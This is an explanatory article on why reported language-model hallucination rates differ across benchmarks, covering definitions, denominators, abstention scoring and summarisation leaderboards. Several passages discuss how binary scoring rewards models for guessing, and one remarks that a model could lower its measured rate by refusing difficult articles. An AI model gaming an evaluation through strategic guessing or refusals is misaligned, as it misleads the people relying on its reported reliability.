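# Why Measured Hallucination Rates Disagree, and How to Standardise What Counts

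## What a hallucination rate is and what it can count

A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. It sometimes produces text that is false or has no basis in the material the user supplied, which researchers call a hallucination. A hallucination rate is the number of hallucinations a tester counts in a model's output, divided by some total. Testers usually obtain it from a benchmark, a set of tasks they give to many models in the same way. A grader, either a person or another language model, decides which outputs count as hallucinations.

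Hallucination rates for a single model can differ widely between tests. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a rate of 4.2% on an internal hallucination benchmark. Six days later Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent model-testing company, reported a rate of 51% on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had 12.2% on the first test and 92% on the second. Both tests give Astra a lower rate than Sol, but Astra's rate on AA-Omniscience is about twelve times its rate on OpenAI's benchmark.

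Part of the gap comes from how the rate is calculated. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the page for the test's current version, defines it as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not fully correct. This excludes correct answers, so a model can answer many questions correctly and still have a hallucination rate of 51%.

Part of the difference probably comes from subject matter. OpenAI's results table lists the internal benchmark by name only, among tests of alignment, or whether a model behaves as its makers intend. Elsewhere, the announcement says Astra was about a third as likely as Sol to make false claims about its own abilities in an evaluation. That is close to the fall from 12.2% to 4.2% on the internal benchmark, a factor of 2.9, so the two may well be the same test. If they are, the 4.2% concerns Astra's claims about itself, while the 51% concerns its knowledge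 of subjects such as law, health or software. This is a guess from matching numbers, but there is little other evidence of what the 4.2% counts.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the announcement and found that the 4.2% itself had dropped to 2% on the afternoon of the launch and returned to 4.2% by the following evening. Sol's rate went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. A company spokesperson told the magazine that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, which is large relative to a rate of 4.2%. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that Astra's system card, the technical document that accompanies the release, has "barely any details about the evaluation" and omits even the number of test items. Without that number, readers can't calculate how much the rate could change by chance.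 The 95% margin around 4.2% is roughly 1.8 points either way with 500 items and under 0.6 with 5,000.

### The six choices behind a rate

Anyone who reports a hallucination rate has made six choices, whether or not the report states them.

1. The event: which kind of fault counts as a hallucination.
2. The unit: whether the tester counts claims, whole responses, questions or citations.
3. The denominator: the total by which the tester divides the count.
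4. The prompts: which questions or tasks the model receives.
5. The source of truth: the document, database or expert that settles whether a statement is right.
6. The grader: the person or model that compares each output with that source.

The model's settings, such as how long it reasons and whether it can search the web, also change the measured rate. They are not on the list because they change the system being tested rather than how hallucinations are counted.

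The choice of unit can reverse a ranking even within one chart. On ChatGPT traffic with web browsing switched on, OpenAI found that 12.7% of its o3 model's claims were incorrect and that 22.0% of o3's responses contained at least one major incorrect claim. The figures for the older GPT-4o were 12.9% and 20.6%, so o3 did slightly better than GPT-4o per claim but worse per response. The event being counted also changes with the unit, because the response figures leave out minor errors, which could only have raised them.

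Differences in denominators cause more disagreement between reported rates. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Meta and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, tested thirteen models on 5,000 short questions based on Wikipedia. It reported three figures for each model: the share of questions it refused, the share of its attempted answers that were wrong, and the share of all questions it got right. These figures can be used to calculate rates over other denominators. For example, GPT-4o attempted 95.87% of the questions and got 45.15% of those wrong, so it gave wrong answers to 43% of all questions.

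| Model | Refused | Wrong, out of all questions | Wrong, out of attempted answers | Wrong, out of all responses that were not correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 64% | 19% | 51% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 43% | 45% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57% | 12% | 27% | 17% |

GPT-4o has a lower hallucination rate than Claude 3 Haiku over attempted answers, but its rate is more than twice Haiku's over all questions and four times Haiku's in the last column, which uses Artificial Analysis's denominator. The answers and grading are the same in each case, and the comparison changes because Haiku declined to answer most of the questions. None of these rates is a mistake. Someone deciding whether to believe an answer needs the rate over attempted answers, while a service operator who wants to know how many false statements reach users per thousand questions needs the rate over all questions.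 The last column describes what a model does when it fails to produce the right answer, but gives almost no information about how often that happens.

A hallucination rate depends as much on the prompts as on how it is calculated. Bang and colleagues sorted Wikipedia pages into ten bands by how central each page is in the site's link network, a stand-in for how often its content is likely to appear in training data, and drew 500 pages from each band. A test that drew mostly on well-known pages would have had a different case mix (the proportion of easy to hard items) and very probably lower rates. Another HalluLens task asks about things that do not exist, such as an invented animal, and counts it as a fault if the model describes them as real. Llama 3.1 405B did so 7% of the time, compared with its 27% hallucination rate on the Wikipedia questions it attempted. GPT-4o's rates were 42% and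 45%, respectively. When Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy from its own test in October 2026, most models' net scores fell although no model had changed.

Errors in the source of truth set a minimum for the measured hallucination rate. Bang and colleagues had a language model write the reference answers from the Wikipedia text, checked a subset, and found 2.8% of that subset incorrect. A flawless model would therefore have shown a hallucination rate of nearly 3%, not much below the rate OpenAI reports for Astra on its internal test.

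A hallucination rate also depends on the grader's threshold. The company Vectara, which ranks models by how well they summarise documents, uses a detection model to score each summary and counts those scoring below 0.5 as hallucinations. With a threshold of 0.6, every model's rate would be the same or higher for the same summaries.

### True but unsupported, supported but false

Most of the confusion over the word "hallucination" starts with the event being counted and the source of truth it is checked against, which are hard to separate. A factuality error is a statement that is false about the world. A faithfulness error is a statement that the supplied document contradicts or does not support, whether or not it is true.

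Suppose a user asks for a summary of a travel article that misprints the year the Eiffel Tower opened as 1899 instead of 1889. If the summary repeats 1899, a tester who checks it against the article will pass it, but a tester who checks it against an encyclopaedia will fail it. The verdicts are reversed if the summary instead adds that Gustave Eiffel's company built the tower, which is true but not in the article. Even correcting the year to 1889 counts as a faithfulness error, because the article gives 1899.

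Which of these faults matters depends on the task. A lawyer who wants a summary of a witness statement needs to know what the witness claimed, including any mistakes, while a student asking about the tower wants the right year.

The word "hallucination" gradually came to cover both faults. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces it back to machine translation, where researchers in 2019 used it for translations unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers working on summarisation then applied it to any passage that the document does not support, even a true one. Once models began to answer questions without a source document, the meaning widened to include fluent statements that are false about the world, though testers often did not specify which account of the world they were using. Most recently, the term has been extended to agents, which are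 models that act on a computer over many steps. An agent hallucinates in this sense when it clicks a button that is not on the web page or carries on as though a failed step had succeeded. This usage counts actions, whether or not the agent makes a statement.

### How far the definitions diverge

Bang and colleagues object to this wider definition and would keep hallucination and factuality separate. They define a hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the model's training data or the user's input. Factuality is correctness by an outside standard, which changes over time and which people sometimes dispute. Their example is a question about the latest Summer Olympics. If a model's training data ends in 2023 and it names the Tokyo Games, its answer is wrong after the summer of 2024. The answer is still not a hallucination by their definition, because it matches the training data.

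They separate the two faults because each needs a different repair. Teaching a model to decline when it is unsure reduces hallucination but does not add to its knowledge. Giving it a search tool supplies the missing knowledge. If a single score combines both faults, a developer cannot tell which repair worked.

Hardly anyone outside the developer can inspect a model's training data. Bang and colleagues therefore take their questions from Wikipedia, assuming that most advanced models have trained on it. Their grader marks an answer wrong when it disagrees with a Wikipedia page. This only approximates the definition, because a model that had learned a different answer from another website would be marked as hallucinating even though the definition would not count its answer as a hallucination.

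Papers also define the sub-types of hallucination differently. A widely cited 2023 survey by Ji and colleagues calls a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the source and extrinsic if the source can neither confirm nor refute it. Bang and colleagues use the same names, but call a hallucination extrinsic if it is inconsistent with the training data and intrinsic if it contradicts the input or lacks support in it. The added remark about Eiffel's company is therefore extrinsic under Ji's definition and intrinsic under Bang's. An extrinsic rate based on one definition measures something different from an extrinsic rate based on the other.

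Benchmarks also differ on whether to count errors that a model learned from its training data. Liu and colleagues describe HALoGEN, a 2025 benchmark that sorts hallucinations into three types by origin. One type covers wrong facts that were in the training data and facts that the model took out of context. HalluLens excludes errors learned from wrong facts in the training data, and for the same reason Bang and colleagues reclassify TruthfulQA, a popular test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, as a test of factuality.

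Some researchers use the word for faults that few readers would guess. A 2025 study of hate-speech detection counted a model's failure to follow the required answer format as a hallucination. Scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration define a hallucination as a plausible error, and accept that it may be harmless. Other researchers single out confabulation, meaning wrong answers that vary arbitrarily from one run to the next, so a model that gives the same wrong answer every time is not confabulating. Detecting confabulation requires repeated runs of the same prompt, while the other definitions can be applied to a single run.

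Applying four of these standards to invented cases shows how little they overlap.

| Case | Factuality test | Bang and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Confabulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model repeats, on every run, a popular myth found in its training text | Counts | Does not count | Counts, if the tester takes the real world as reference | Does not count |
| The model invents a birth date for an obscure person, and a new one on each run | Counts | Counts | Counts, if a record of the true date exists | Counts |
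| A summary adds a true detail that the article lacks | Does not count | Counts | Counts only if the tester declares the article complete | Does not count |
| A summary repeats the article's misprint | Counts | Does not count | Depends on whether article or world has priority | Does not count |

Only the invented birth date counts under all four, and even there one of them attaches a condition.

### One definition, many, or another word

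The conditions in the table's fourth column are deliberate, because Liu and colleagues want a single definition that each tester must complete by specifying a reference world. This world consists of a set of possible states of affairs, the history of the interaction, and rules about which combinations are admissible. The tester also states which part of the world is relevant to the prompt and sets a conflict policy for deciding which source to follow when two disagree. Together, these determine whether each claim in an output is true, false or unknown. An output contains a hallucination if and only if at least one of its observable claims is false.

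In one example from Liu and colleagues, a company misses analysts' expectations, but a model writes in its summary that the company exceeded them. The reference world is the article, the policy is that nothing outside the article may override it, and the claim is false. In another, an agent is instructed to click "Submit" on a payment form whose only buttons are "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel", and it tries to click a Submit button anyway. Here the reference world is the page's code, which outranks the instructions. The same scheme covers both cases, but it excludes an agent that has correct beliefs about its surroundings and ignores its goal, which Liu and colleagues call an instruction-following error. On that reading, the answers in the wrong format from the hate-speech study would not count as hallucinations if they contained no false claim.

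This helps because it makes testers write down something they often leave unsaid, but it settles less than the word "unified" suggests. Claims with the value "unknown" do not count as hallucinations, so the treatment of an unsupported addition to a summary depends on whether the tester has declared the source document complete. If so, anything the document omits is false; otherwise, the addition is unknown and the summary passes. Two testers could therefore both use the definition, both name the article as their reference world, and still report different rates for the same summaries. A model that declines to answer makes no claim about the subject and so does not hallucinate, but the definition doesn't specify whether to include the refusal in the total. It also leaves open the choice of prompts and grader. Liu and colleagues plan benchmarks built on synthetic worlds, in which every fact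 is known by construction. That would settle the source of truth, but the prompts would not resemble anyone's actual work.

The first argument for letting experts in each field define hallucination is that errors differ in their consequences. Under Liu's definition, one false claim is enough, so a misspelt street name counts as much as a wrong drug dose. A physician or a judge would not count that way, and someone outside the profession may not be able to tell a trivial error from a dangerous one. Specialists can also name faults that a general scheme would never list, such as citing a real court decision for something it does not hold. But separate definitions make rates hard to compare. A hospital and a law firm using the same model would publish rates that measure different things, and Bang and colleagues already complain that benchmarks either leave the type of hallucination unstated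 or use conflicting categories.

The two camps are closer than they look. A panel of radiologists could write the reference world and the conflict policy that Liu's scheme requires, and a specialist definition that omits them is incomplete. The camps still disagree about whether a hallucination is any false claim or only one that matters for the task. A general definition cannot settle this, because the answer differs between tasks. A field that does settle it should probably publish the count of all false claims next to the count of serious ones, so that outsiders have at least one number they can use.

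A 2026 radiology audit reported "report-label discordance" instead of hallucination. The term names the two things being compared and leaves open which one is wrong. This is useful when the source of truth is itself doubtful, because counting a disagreement as a hallucination wrongly blames the model if the label is the one in error. The narrower term also discourages misleading comparisons with figures such as the 4.2% in a product launch. But clinicians want to know how often the report is wrong, which a discordance rate doesn't measure, and a reviewer searching the literature for studies of hallucination may miss the audit.

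## Question tests without sources: how abstentions change the rate

Many published hallucination rates come from closed-book tests. The tester asks a model short factual questions and gives it no documents, search engine or other tools, so the model can draw only on what it retained from training. Each question has one reference answer, such as a date, a name or a number. A grader compares the model's answer with the reference and marks it correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. A short answer usually contains a single claim, which avoids much of the argument about what counts as a hallucination. Testers still have to decide how to count abstentions, where the model declines to answer.

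### How AA-Omniscience works

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the test on which GPT-6 Astra later had its rate of 51%. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. An automated agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from official documentation and other authoritative publications, then revised or discarded the bad ones. For example, it changed "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?", which has many answers, to ask for the 2020 Privy Council case. It discarded a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified, because that tests knowledge of a web page rather than of Python.

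The agent also tested each question on models from many laboratories and used the results to keep the set difficult. The rates therefore describe how models behave on questions that only a specialist should be able to answer. They do not estimate how often a model misleads someone asking ordinary questions, and Jackson and colleagues warn against applying their results to question sets of a different difficulty. They also acknowledge that questions written by GPT-5 may favour models from the same family.

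Before each question, the model is instructed to give only the answer and to be clear if it does not know, since "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". Another language model grades the response. For a question about the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct because it lacks the required decimal place, and "28.0" is incorrect. If the model replies that it is not certain without checking a table, the response counts as not attempted.

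The boundaries between these classes are less clear than the example suggests. The grader's instructions include a question about a version of NumPy, a software library, whose reference answer is 1.5.0. The grader must mark "1.5" as incorrect, which adds to the hallucination count, even though the instructions describe that answer as "correct but incomplete". In another example, the model says it does not know who first proposed a certain thought experiment, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The reference answer is Ginet, but the grade is "not attempted". A hedged guess is therefore treated as an abstention whether it is right or wrong.

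Jackson and colleagues calculate three measures from the numbers of correct answers (*c*), partly correct answers (*p*), incorrect answers (*i*) and abstentions (*a*).

- Accuracy = *c* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)
- Net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)
- Hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)

The net score, called the Omniscience Index, runs from −100 to 100 and is positive only if a model gives more correct answers than incorrect ones. Multiplying the hallucination rate by the share of questions the model did not get fully correct gives the share of all questions it got wrong. Subtracting the net score from accuracy, with both in percentage points, gives the same result.

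Version 1.1, which replaced this set in October 2026, has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company dropped the questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published with the original, corrected others that were ambiguous or wrong, and added new ones. It warns that scores from the two versions are not directly comparable.

### Two models and four rates

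Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Cohere's Command A+ behave in nearly opposite ways on this test. On the original question set, Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of questions and got 67.2% of all questions right, the highest accuracy Artificial Analysis (2026) had measured at the time, but its hallucination rate was 72.6%. Command A+ had an accuracy of only 9%, but Artificial Analysis' *Cohere launches open weights model Command A+* (2026) ranked it first for avoiding hallucination when it launched in May 2026, with a rate of 14%.

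Out of every 1,000 questions, Fable 5.1 got 672 right and 238 wrong, gave about 24 partly correct answers and declined 66. Command A+ got about 90 right and 127 wrong. It declined nearly all the rest and gave an unknown number of partly correct answers. Subtracting wrong answers from right ones gives net scores of 43 and −4 per 100 questions, which match the scores the company published. The third row of the table excludes partly correct answers.

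| Measure | Claude Fable 5.1 | Command A+ |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, out of all questions | 67% | 9% |
| Wrong, out of all questions | 24% | 13% |
| Wrong, out of correct and wrong answers | 26% | 59% |
| Wrong, out of all responses not fully correct (the published rate) | 73% | 14% |

Command A+ looks five times better than Fable 5.1 by the published rate and about twice as good over all questions. But when Command A+ answers, it is more likely to be wrong than right, while about three in four of Fable's answers are right. Someone who chooses Command A+ for trustworthy answers based only on the published rate will therefore choose the wrong model. Its low rate is still useful to a developer who wants a model to hand off questions it can't answer, for instance to a search tool.

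The reversal almost certainly holds on version 1.1 too. Artificial Analysis gives Fable 5.1 an accuracy of 68% and a net score of 46 on that version, so it got 22% of all questions wrong and has a hallucination rate of about 69%. Command A+ again has a rate of 14%, so it got at most 14% of all questions wrong. For its attempted answers to be as reliable as Fable's, its accuracy would have to be about 30%, more than three times what it was on the original set.

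Gemini 4 Carbon, from Google, does well on every measure. It has the highest net score on version 1.1, at 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. These figures imply that it got about 59% of questions right and under 5% wrong. It answered fewer questions correctly than Fable 5.1 but made about a fifth as many errors.

### How the rate gets misquoted

Artificial Analysis, which invented the measure, has itself described it in ways that would give different numbers. Its launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), defines the hallucination rate as incorrect answers divided by the total of incorrect answers and abstentions. This leaves out partly correct answers and would make Fable 5.1's rate on the original set 78%. The company's article on Fable 5.1 describes the 72.6% as the share of questions the model attempted among those it did not get correct. Read literally, this gives 80%, because partly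 correct answers are attempts. Only the formula in the paper gives 72.6%. These gaps are much smaller than those in the table, but they are as large as many of the differences between competing models.

A larger misunderstanding arises when writers put accuracy and the hallucination rate side by side as though they were shares of the same total. The newsletter article *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview 54% accuracy "with an 88 percent hallucination rate". These figures add up to 142% because the second applies only to the 46% of questions the model did not answer correctly. It got about 40% of all the questions wrong, but a reader could easily conclude that nearly nine in ten of its answers were false. The article's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, 43% accuracy and a 58% hallucination rate, mean that it got about 33%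 wrong. The 30-point gap between the two models' hallucination rates is therefore a gap of about seven points when measured over all questions.

The launch announcement opens by saying that all but three models are more likely to hallucinate than to give a correct answer. This is true if "hallucinate" means giving a wrong answer to a question drawn from the whole set. One of the three exceptions was Claude 4.1 Opus, with an accuracy of 36% and a hallucination rate of 48%. A reader who compared those two figures would think the claim was false, but the model answered only 31% of all questions wrong, which is less than the 36% it answered correctly.

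"Hallucinates 51% of the time" would be a misquotation for the same reason. Shortly before version 1.1 appeared, Artificial Analysis listed net scores of 44 and 43 for two GPT-6 Astra settings. If the 51% belongs to either setting, Astra got about 19% of the questions wrong. The 4.2% from OpenAI's internal benchmark can't be read as "4.2% of the time" either, because the launch announcement doesn't give a denominator.

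### Why the scoring encourages guessing

Abstentions vary so much between models partly because most tests give no credit for them. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students in an exam. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer earns zero, the same as a blank, a student should never leave a blank. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to respond only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. A random date has about one chance in 365 of being right, so under this scoring it earns slightly more on average than "I don't know".

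A binary grader awards only 0 or 1 and always gives an abstention 0. Whatever probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers, at least one response has a positive chance of earning the point, so it has a higher expected score than abstaining. If two models have the same knowledge, but one abstains whenever it is unsure and never hallucinates while the other guesses, the second will score higher on every binary test. A developer who selects models by their scores will therefore choose the model that guesses.

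Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined grade this way, including GPQA (graduate-level science questions), SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields). The tenth, WildBench, has a language model score conversations from 1 to 10, and may score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a hallucination. They conclude that more hallucination tests will not help much while the tests developers care about most still reward guessing.

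Their remedy is to charge for errors and to state the charge in the question. The model is told to answer only if it is more than *t* confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and an error costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. Suppose the model's chance of being right is *q*. The expected score for answering is then

*q* − (1 − *q*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero exactly when *q* is greater than *t*. A threshold of 50% makes an error cost 1 point, and a threshold of 90% makes it cost 9. At 75% the cost is 3 (the paper prints 2, which is a slip). Some exams for people have long worked like this, among them India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT.

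The net score in AA-Omniscience subtracts 1 point per error, so answering raises the expected score only when a model is more than 50% confident. Near that threshold, answering more questions can raise the hallucination rate without changing the net score. Fable 5 had an accuracy of 65.4% and a hallucination rate of 63.6% on the original set, so it got 22.0% of all questions wrong. Its successor, Fable 5.1, answered another 1.8% of the questions correctly and another 1.8% incorrectly. The net score was unchanged, but the hallucination rate rose by nine points. Anthropic reports a similar pattern for another of its models, Mythos 5.1, which abstains less often than Mythos 5 on closed-book questions, gives more correct and more incorrect answers, and has a slightly lower net score.

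AA-Omniscience follows only half of the proposal, however. Its prompt describes abstaining as better than being wrong but does not specify how much better. Under the net score, a model that is 60% sure of an answer should give it, but the instruction could be taken to require near certainty. Kalai and colleagues argue that an unstated threshold forces a trade-off between accuracy and errors, so no model can be best in general unless it is always correct. With a stated threshold, one model could be best at every setting. A tester could also raise the threshold and check whether the model abstains more and errs less, as it should.

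A scoring rule can penalise errors and still encourage guessing. OpenAI released SimpleQA, a closed-book test of short questions, in 2024, and Google researchers published a cleaned-up set of 1,000 of its questions in 2025 as SimpleQA Verified. Both summarise results with an F-score, the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. If *c* here is the first of these shares and *s* is coverage, the share of questions attempted, the F-score is 2*c*/(1 + *s*). Attempting one more question raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is greater than half the current F-score.

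This threshold is lowest for the models that can answer the fewest questions correctly. With its results on the original AA-Omniscience set, Fable 5.1 would have an F-score of about 70% and would raise it with any guess that had more than a 35% chance of being right. Command A+ would have an F-score of about 15% and could raise it with guesses that had only a 7 or 8% chance. A developer trying to raise Command A+'s F-score would therefore train it to guess on questions where it now abstains, even though abstaining put it in first place at its launch.

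The mathematics of Kalai and colleagues' argument is hard to dispute, but it concerns the best response to a scoring rule. It doesn't establish how closely developers actually train their models to fit such rules. The wide spread in abstention rates suggests that developers have room to choose. Command A+ and Gemini 4 Carbon guess far less than Fable 5.1, although all three were developed when the same binary benchmarks were in use.

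### Who sets the price of an error

Setting a penalty requires a judgement about how bad a wrong answer is compared with no answer. Kalai and colleagues write that the penalty would ideally reflect the likely real-world harm, which depends on the problem, the application and the users. They think a somewhat arbitrary threshold is acceptable as long as the test states it.

The size of the penalty for an error still matters a great deal for a leaderboard that reports one number. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version of their index might deduct half a point for an error instead of a whole point. On the version 1.1 figures, Gemini 4 Carbon now leads Fable 5.1 by eight points, but the smaller penalty would bring them almost level, at about 56 and 57. With a penalty of 3 points, Carbon would score about 45 and Fable 5.1 about 2. These scores assume that the models would give the same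 answers under each rule. If the prompt stated the higher penalty, Fable 5.1 might abstain more often and narrow the gap. Testing this is a good reason to state the penalty in the prompt.

Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that declined every question would have a net score of 0 under such a rule, which would have placed it fourth of the 36 models in their first results. They did not consider this a practical problem, because every model they tested attempted at least 42% of the questions. Since then, models have come closer to declining everything. Before the change to version 1.1, the lowest hallucination rate on the board was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. It can hardly have known the answers to many specialist questions, so it must have declined nearly all of them.

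A score of zero may be fair to a model that never answers, since it neither informs nor misleads anyone. Command A+, which scored −4, gave more false answers than true ones, and a user who couldn't check them might have been better off without it. But a model that never answers would also have a hallucination rate of 0%, the best possible. Artificial Analysis includes this rate in its overall Intelligence Index, where accuracy on AA-Omniscience has a weight of 10% and 1 minus the hallucination rate has a weight of 5%. A model that never answered would get 5 of those 15 points, while Command A+ would get 5.2 based on its results from the original set.

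Some abstentions are unrelated to what a model knows. Anthropic's safety filters stop Fable 5 from answering certain questions in biology and other sensitive fields, and Anthropic offers testers a fallback that passes these questions to another of its models. The newsletter article *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, with the fallback, and 55.56% when refusals were counted as failures. On AA-Omniscience, the grader's instructions classify every refusal as "not attempted", so a safety filter would lower a model's hallucination rate if it blocked questions the model would have got wrong. Artificial Analysis avoided this by running Fable 5.1 with the fallback on, but another model therefore wrote some of the answers.

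### A different exam for each model

The published hallucination rate has a more basic weakness for comparing models, because each model's rate covers a different set of questions. On the original set, Fable 5.1's rate covered the roughly 2,000 questions it did not get fully right, while Command A+'s covered about 5,500. Fable's 2,000 probably include a larger proportion of very hard questions, and of questions where a common belief or an outdated source points to the wrong answer. Command A+'s set includes many easier questions, where a model may have a better sense of what it doesn't know. This difference may explain some of the gap between 73% and 14%, but the published figures do not show how much. A tester with the individual answers could find out by comparing the two models only on questions that neither got fully right.

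An advantage of this denominator is that adding easy questions doesn't lower the rate. With 1,000 more questions that every model answers correctly, wrong answers would fall as a share of all questions and of attempted ones, but Artificial Analysis's rate would stay the same. This may be why Fable 5.1's rate moved only from 73% to about 69%, and Command A+'s hardly at all, when the company replaced so many of the questions for version 1.1.

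The same property means that a model's hallucination rate can rise when it learns something new. Suppose Fable 5.1 correctly answered an additional 1% of the questions on version 1.1, all of which it had previously declined, and made no new errors. Its accuracy would rise from 68% to 69%, but its hallucination rate would also rise, from about 69% to 71%, because the same number of wrong answers would be divided by a smaller total. In the Intelligence Index, the loss on the hallucination rate would slightly outweigh the gain in accuracy, so the model would score marginally lower. If it had instead corrected answers that used to be wrong, both measures would have improved.

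Something similar may already have happened to Fable 5. When it came out in June 2026, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* gave its hallucination rate as 55% and its net score as 40, which imply it got about 61% of the questions right and 21% wrong. By September, Artificial Analysis put its accuracy at 65.4% and its hallucination rate at 63.6%, which means it got 22% of all questions wrong. Its hallucination rate had risen by almost nine percentage points, although the share of questions it got wrong had risen by less than one. The most likely cause is Artificial Analysis's change of grader in August.

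## Summaries checked against a supplied document

Other hallucination rates come from grounded tests, which count faithfulness errors. The tester gives the model a document, usually to summarise, and checks the output only against that document. Grading is easy to automate because it needs only the two texts.

Developers follow these tests because many products use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant documents and a language model uses them to write an answer. The model's task is then to represent the sources accurately rather than to recall facts.

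### How Vectara's leaderboard works

Vectara, which sells software of this kind, has run the best-known grounded leaderboard since November 2023. Vectara's *Cut the Bull... Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models* describes the original version. The company told each model to summarise about 1,000 documents, mostly news articles, concisely and using only the passage provided. Most were short, with a median length of 217 words and a quarter of the articles at about 42 words or fewer, according to *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Vectara and the University of Waterloo.

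Vectara's detection model, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), then compared each summary with its article. The first version was a small language model with 184 million parameters that Vectara trained to classify summaries as consistent or inconsistent with a source. It scores each summary from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the threshold between the two classes. The resulting rate is response-level, so a summary with one invented detail counts as much as a summary with ten.

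One of the articles was a short police report about plants found in "an elaborate grow house". Google's PaLM model summarised it as a find of cannabis plants worth an estimated £100,000. The article mentions neither cannabis nor a value. Cannabis is a reasonable guess, but nothing in the text supports the £100,000 figure.

Some models refused to summarise articles that mentioned violence or a pornographic website. Vectara's *Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM) leaderboard* defines a model's answer rate as the share of its summaries that are not empty, while Tamber and colleagues write that Vectara tracks refusals by counting responses of five words or fewer. To keep refusals from affecting the comparison, Vectara calculated every model's hallucination rate only on the articles that all the models had summarised. Ecosyste.ms' *hallucination-leaderboard*, a copy of Vectara's results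 page from August 2025, gives the number of these articles as 831 out of 1,000. All models were therefore scored on the same articles, unlike on AA-Omniscience, but one model's refusal could remove an article from every model's score.

The low rates on this leaderboard reflect very few summaries with hallucinations. In August 2025, GPT-5 with high reasoning had a rate of 1.4%, or about 12 of the 831 summaries. GPT-4o, a much older model, had a rate of 1.5%, which is one more summary. The 95% margin of error for GPT-5's rate is about 0.8 percentage points either way.

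### From 1.4% to 15.1%

In late 2025, Vectara replaced the articles because the best models had become too close to tell apart. The new set has more than 7,700 articles from ten fields, including law, medicine, finance and technology. Some are as long as 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Vectara classes about half of the articles as highly complex, including a manual that explains which pins on a chip determine how it starts up.

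The table compares the August 2025 rates with those on the new set. Vectara's launch post gives an exact figure only for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and puts the other four models above 10%. The reported rate for GPT-5 is 15.1%.

| Model | Old articles | New articles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.4% | 15.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.4% | Above 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| Grok 4 | 4.8% | Above 10% |
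| DeepSeek-R1 | 14.3% (7.7% for a later version) | Above 10% |

GPT-5's hallucination rate was half of Flash-Lite's on the old articles and more than four times Flash-Lite's on the new ones. Vectara doesn't specify which version of DeepSeek-R1 it tested on the new articles, so that model's rate may not have risen.

Vectara found that rates on the new set were generally higher for longer articles and consistently higher for complex ones. This is better evidence that GPT-5 summarises long documents badly than the comparison between the two sets is, because the prompt and the detection model were the same throughout. But the long articles may also differ from the short ones in subject and complexity, and the detection model may make more mistakes on long texts.

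The prompt changed along with the articles. It now forbids the model to infer anything or use its own knowledge, limits the summary to 20% of the article's length, and supplies a sentence to use if the model can't summarise the text. If models followed these stricter instructions, their hallucination rates should have fallen, so the prompt probably doesn't explain the rise.

The detection model changed too. The August 2025 results came from HHEM-2.1, while the software directory DEV.co lists HHEM-2.3 in its entry on the new version, *hallucination-leaderboard*. Vectara's *Hallucination Detection: Commercial vs Open Source* compares HHEM-2.3 with HHEM-2.1-Open, the free version of the older model, on summaries from RAGTruth, where people had marked the hallucinations. HHEM-2.3 caught at least 76% of the hallucinated summaries, while the free model caught at most 38%. Sources disagree on whether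 the old leaderboard used the free version or a commercial one. If it used the free one, the new model would catch about twice as many hallucinations in the same summaries, which would raise GPT-5's rate from 1.4% to about 3%. The increase could be larger if GPT-5's errors are subtler than those in RAGTruth.

Longer summaries could also raise the rate, because each additional claim is another chance to make an error. If every claim had the same small chance of being unsupported, GPT-5's summaries would need nearly twelve times as many claims for the rate to rise from 1.4% to 15.1%. Its summaries of the old articles averaged 96 words, so the new ones would have to average about 1,100. The 20% limit permits that length only for articles of at least 5,600 words, so summary length is unlikely to explain most of the rise.

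Vectara also changed the denominator. It now calculates each model's rate on the articles that model summarised, including those other models refused. The company acknowledges that a model could lower its rate by refusing difficult articles, so its chart of the top 25 models includes only models with an answer rate of at least 95%. Refusals can still lower a rate under this rule. A model with a published rate of 3.3% and an answer rate of 95% would have a rate of about 8% if it had summarised the remaining articles and hallucinated in all of them.

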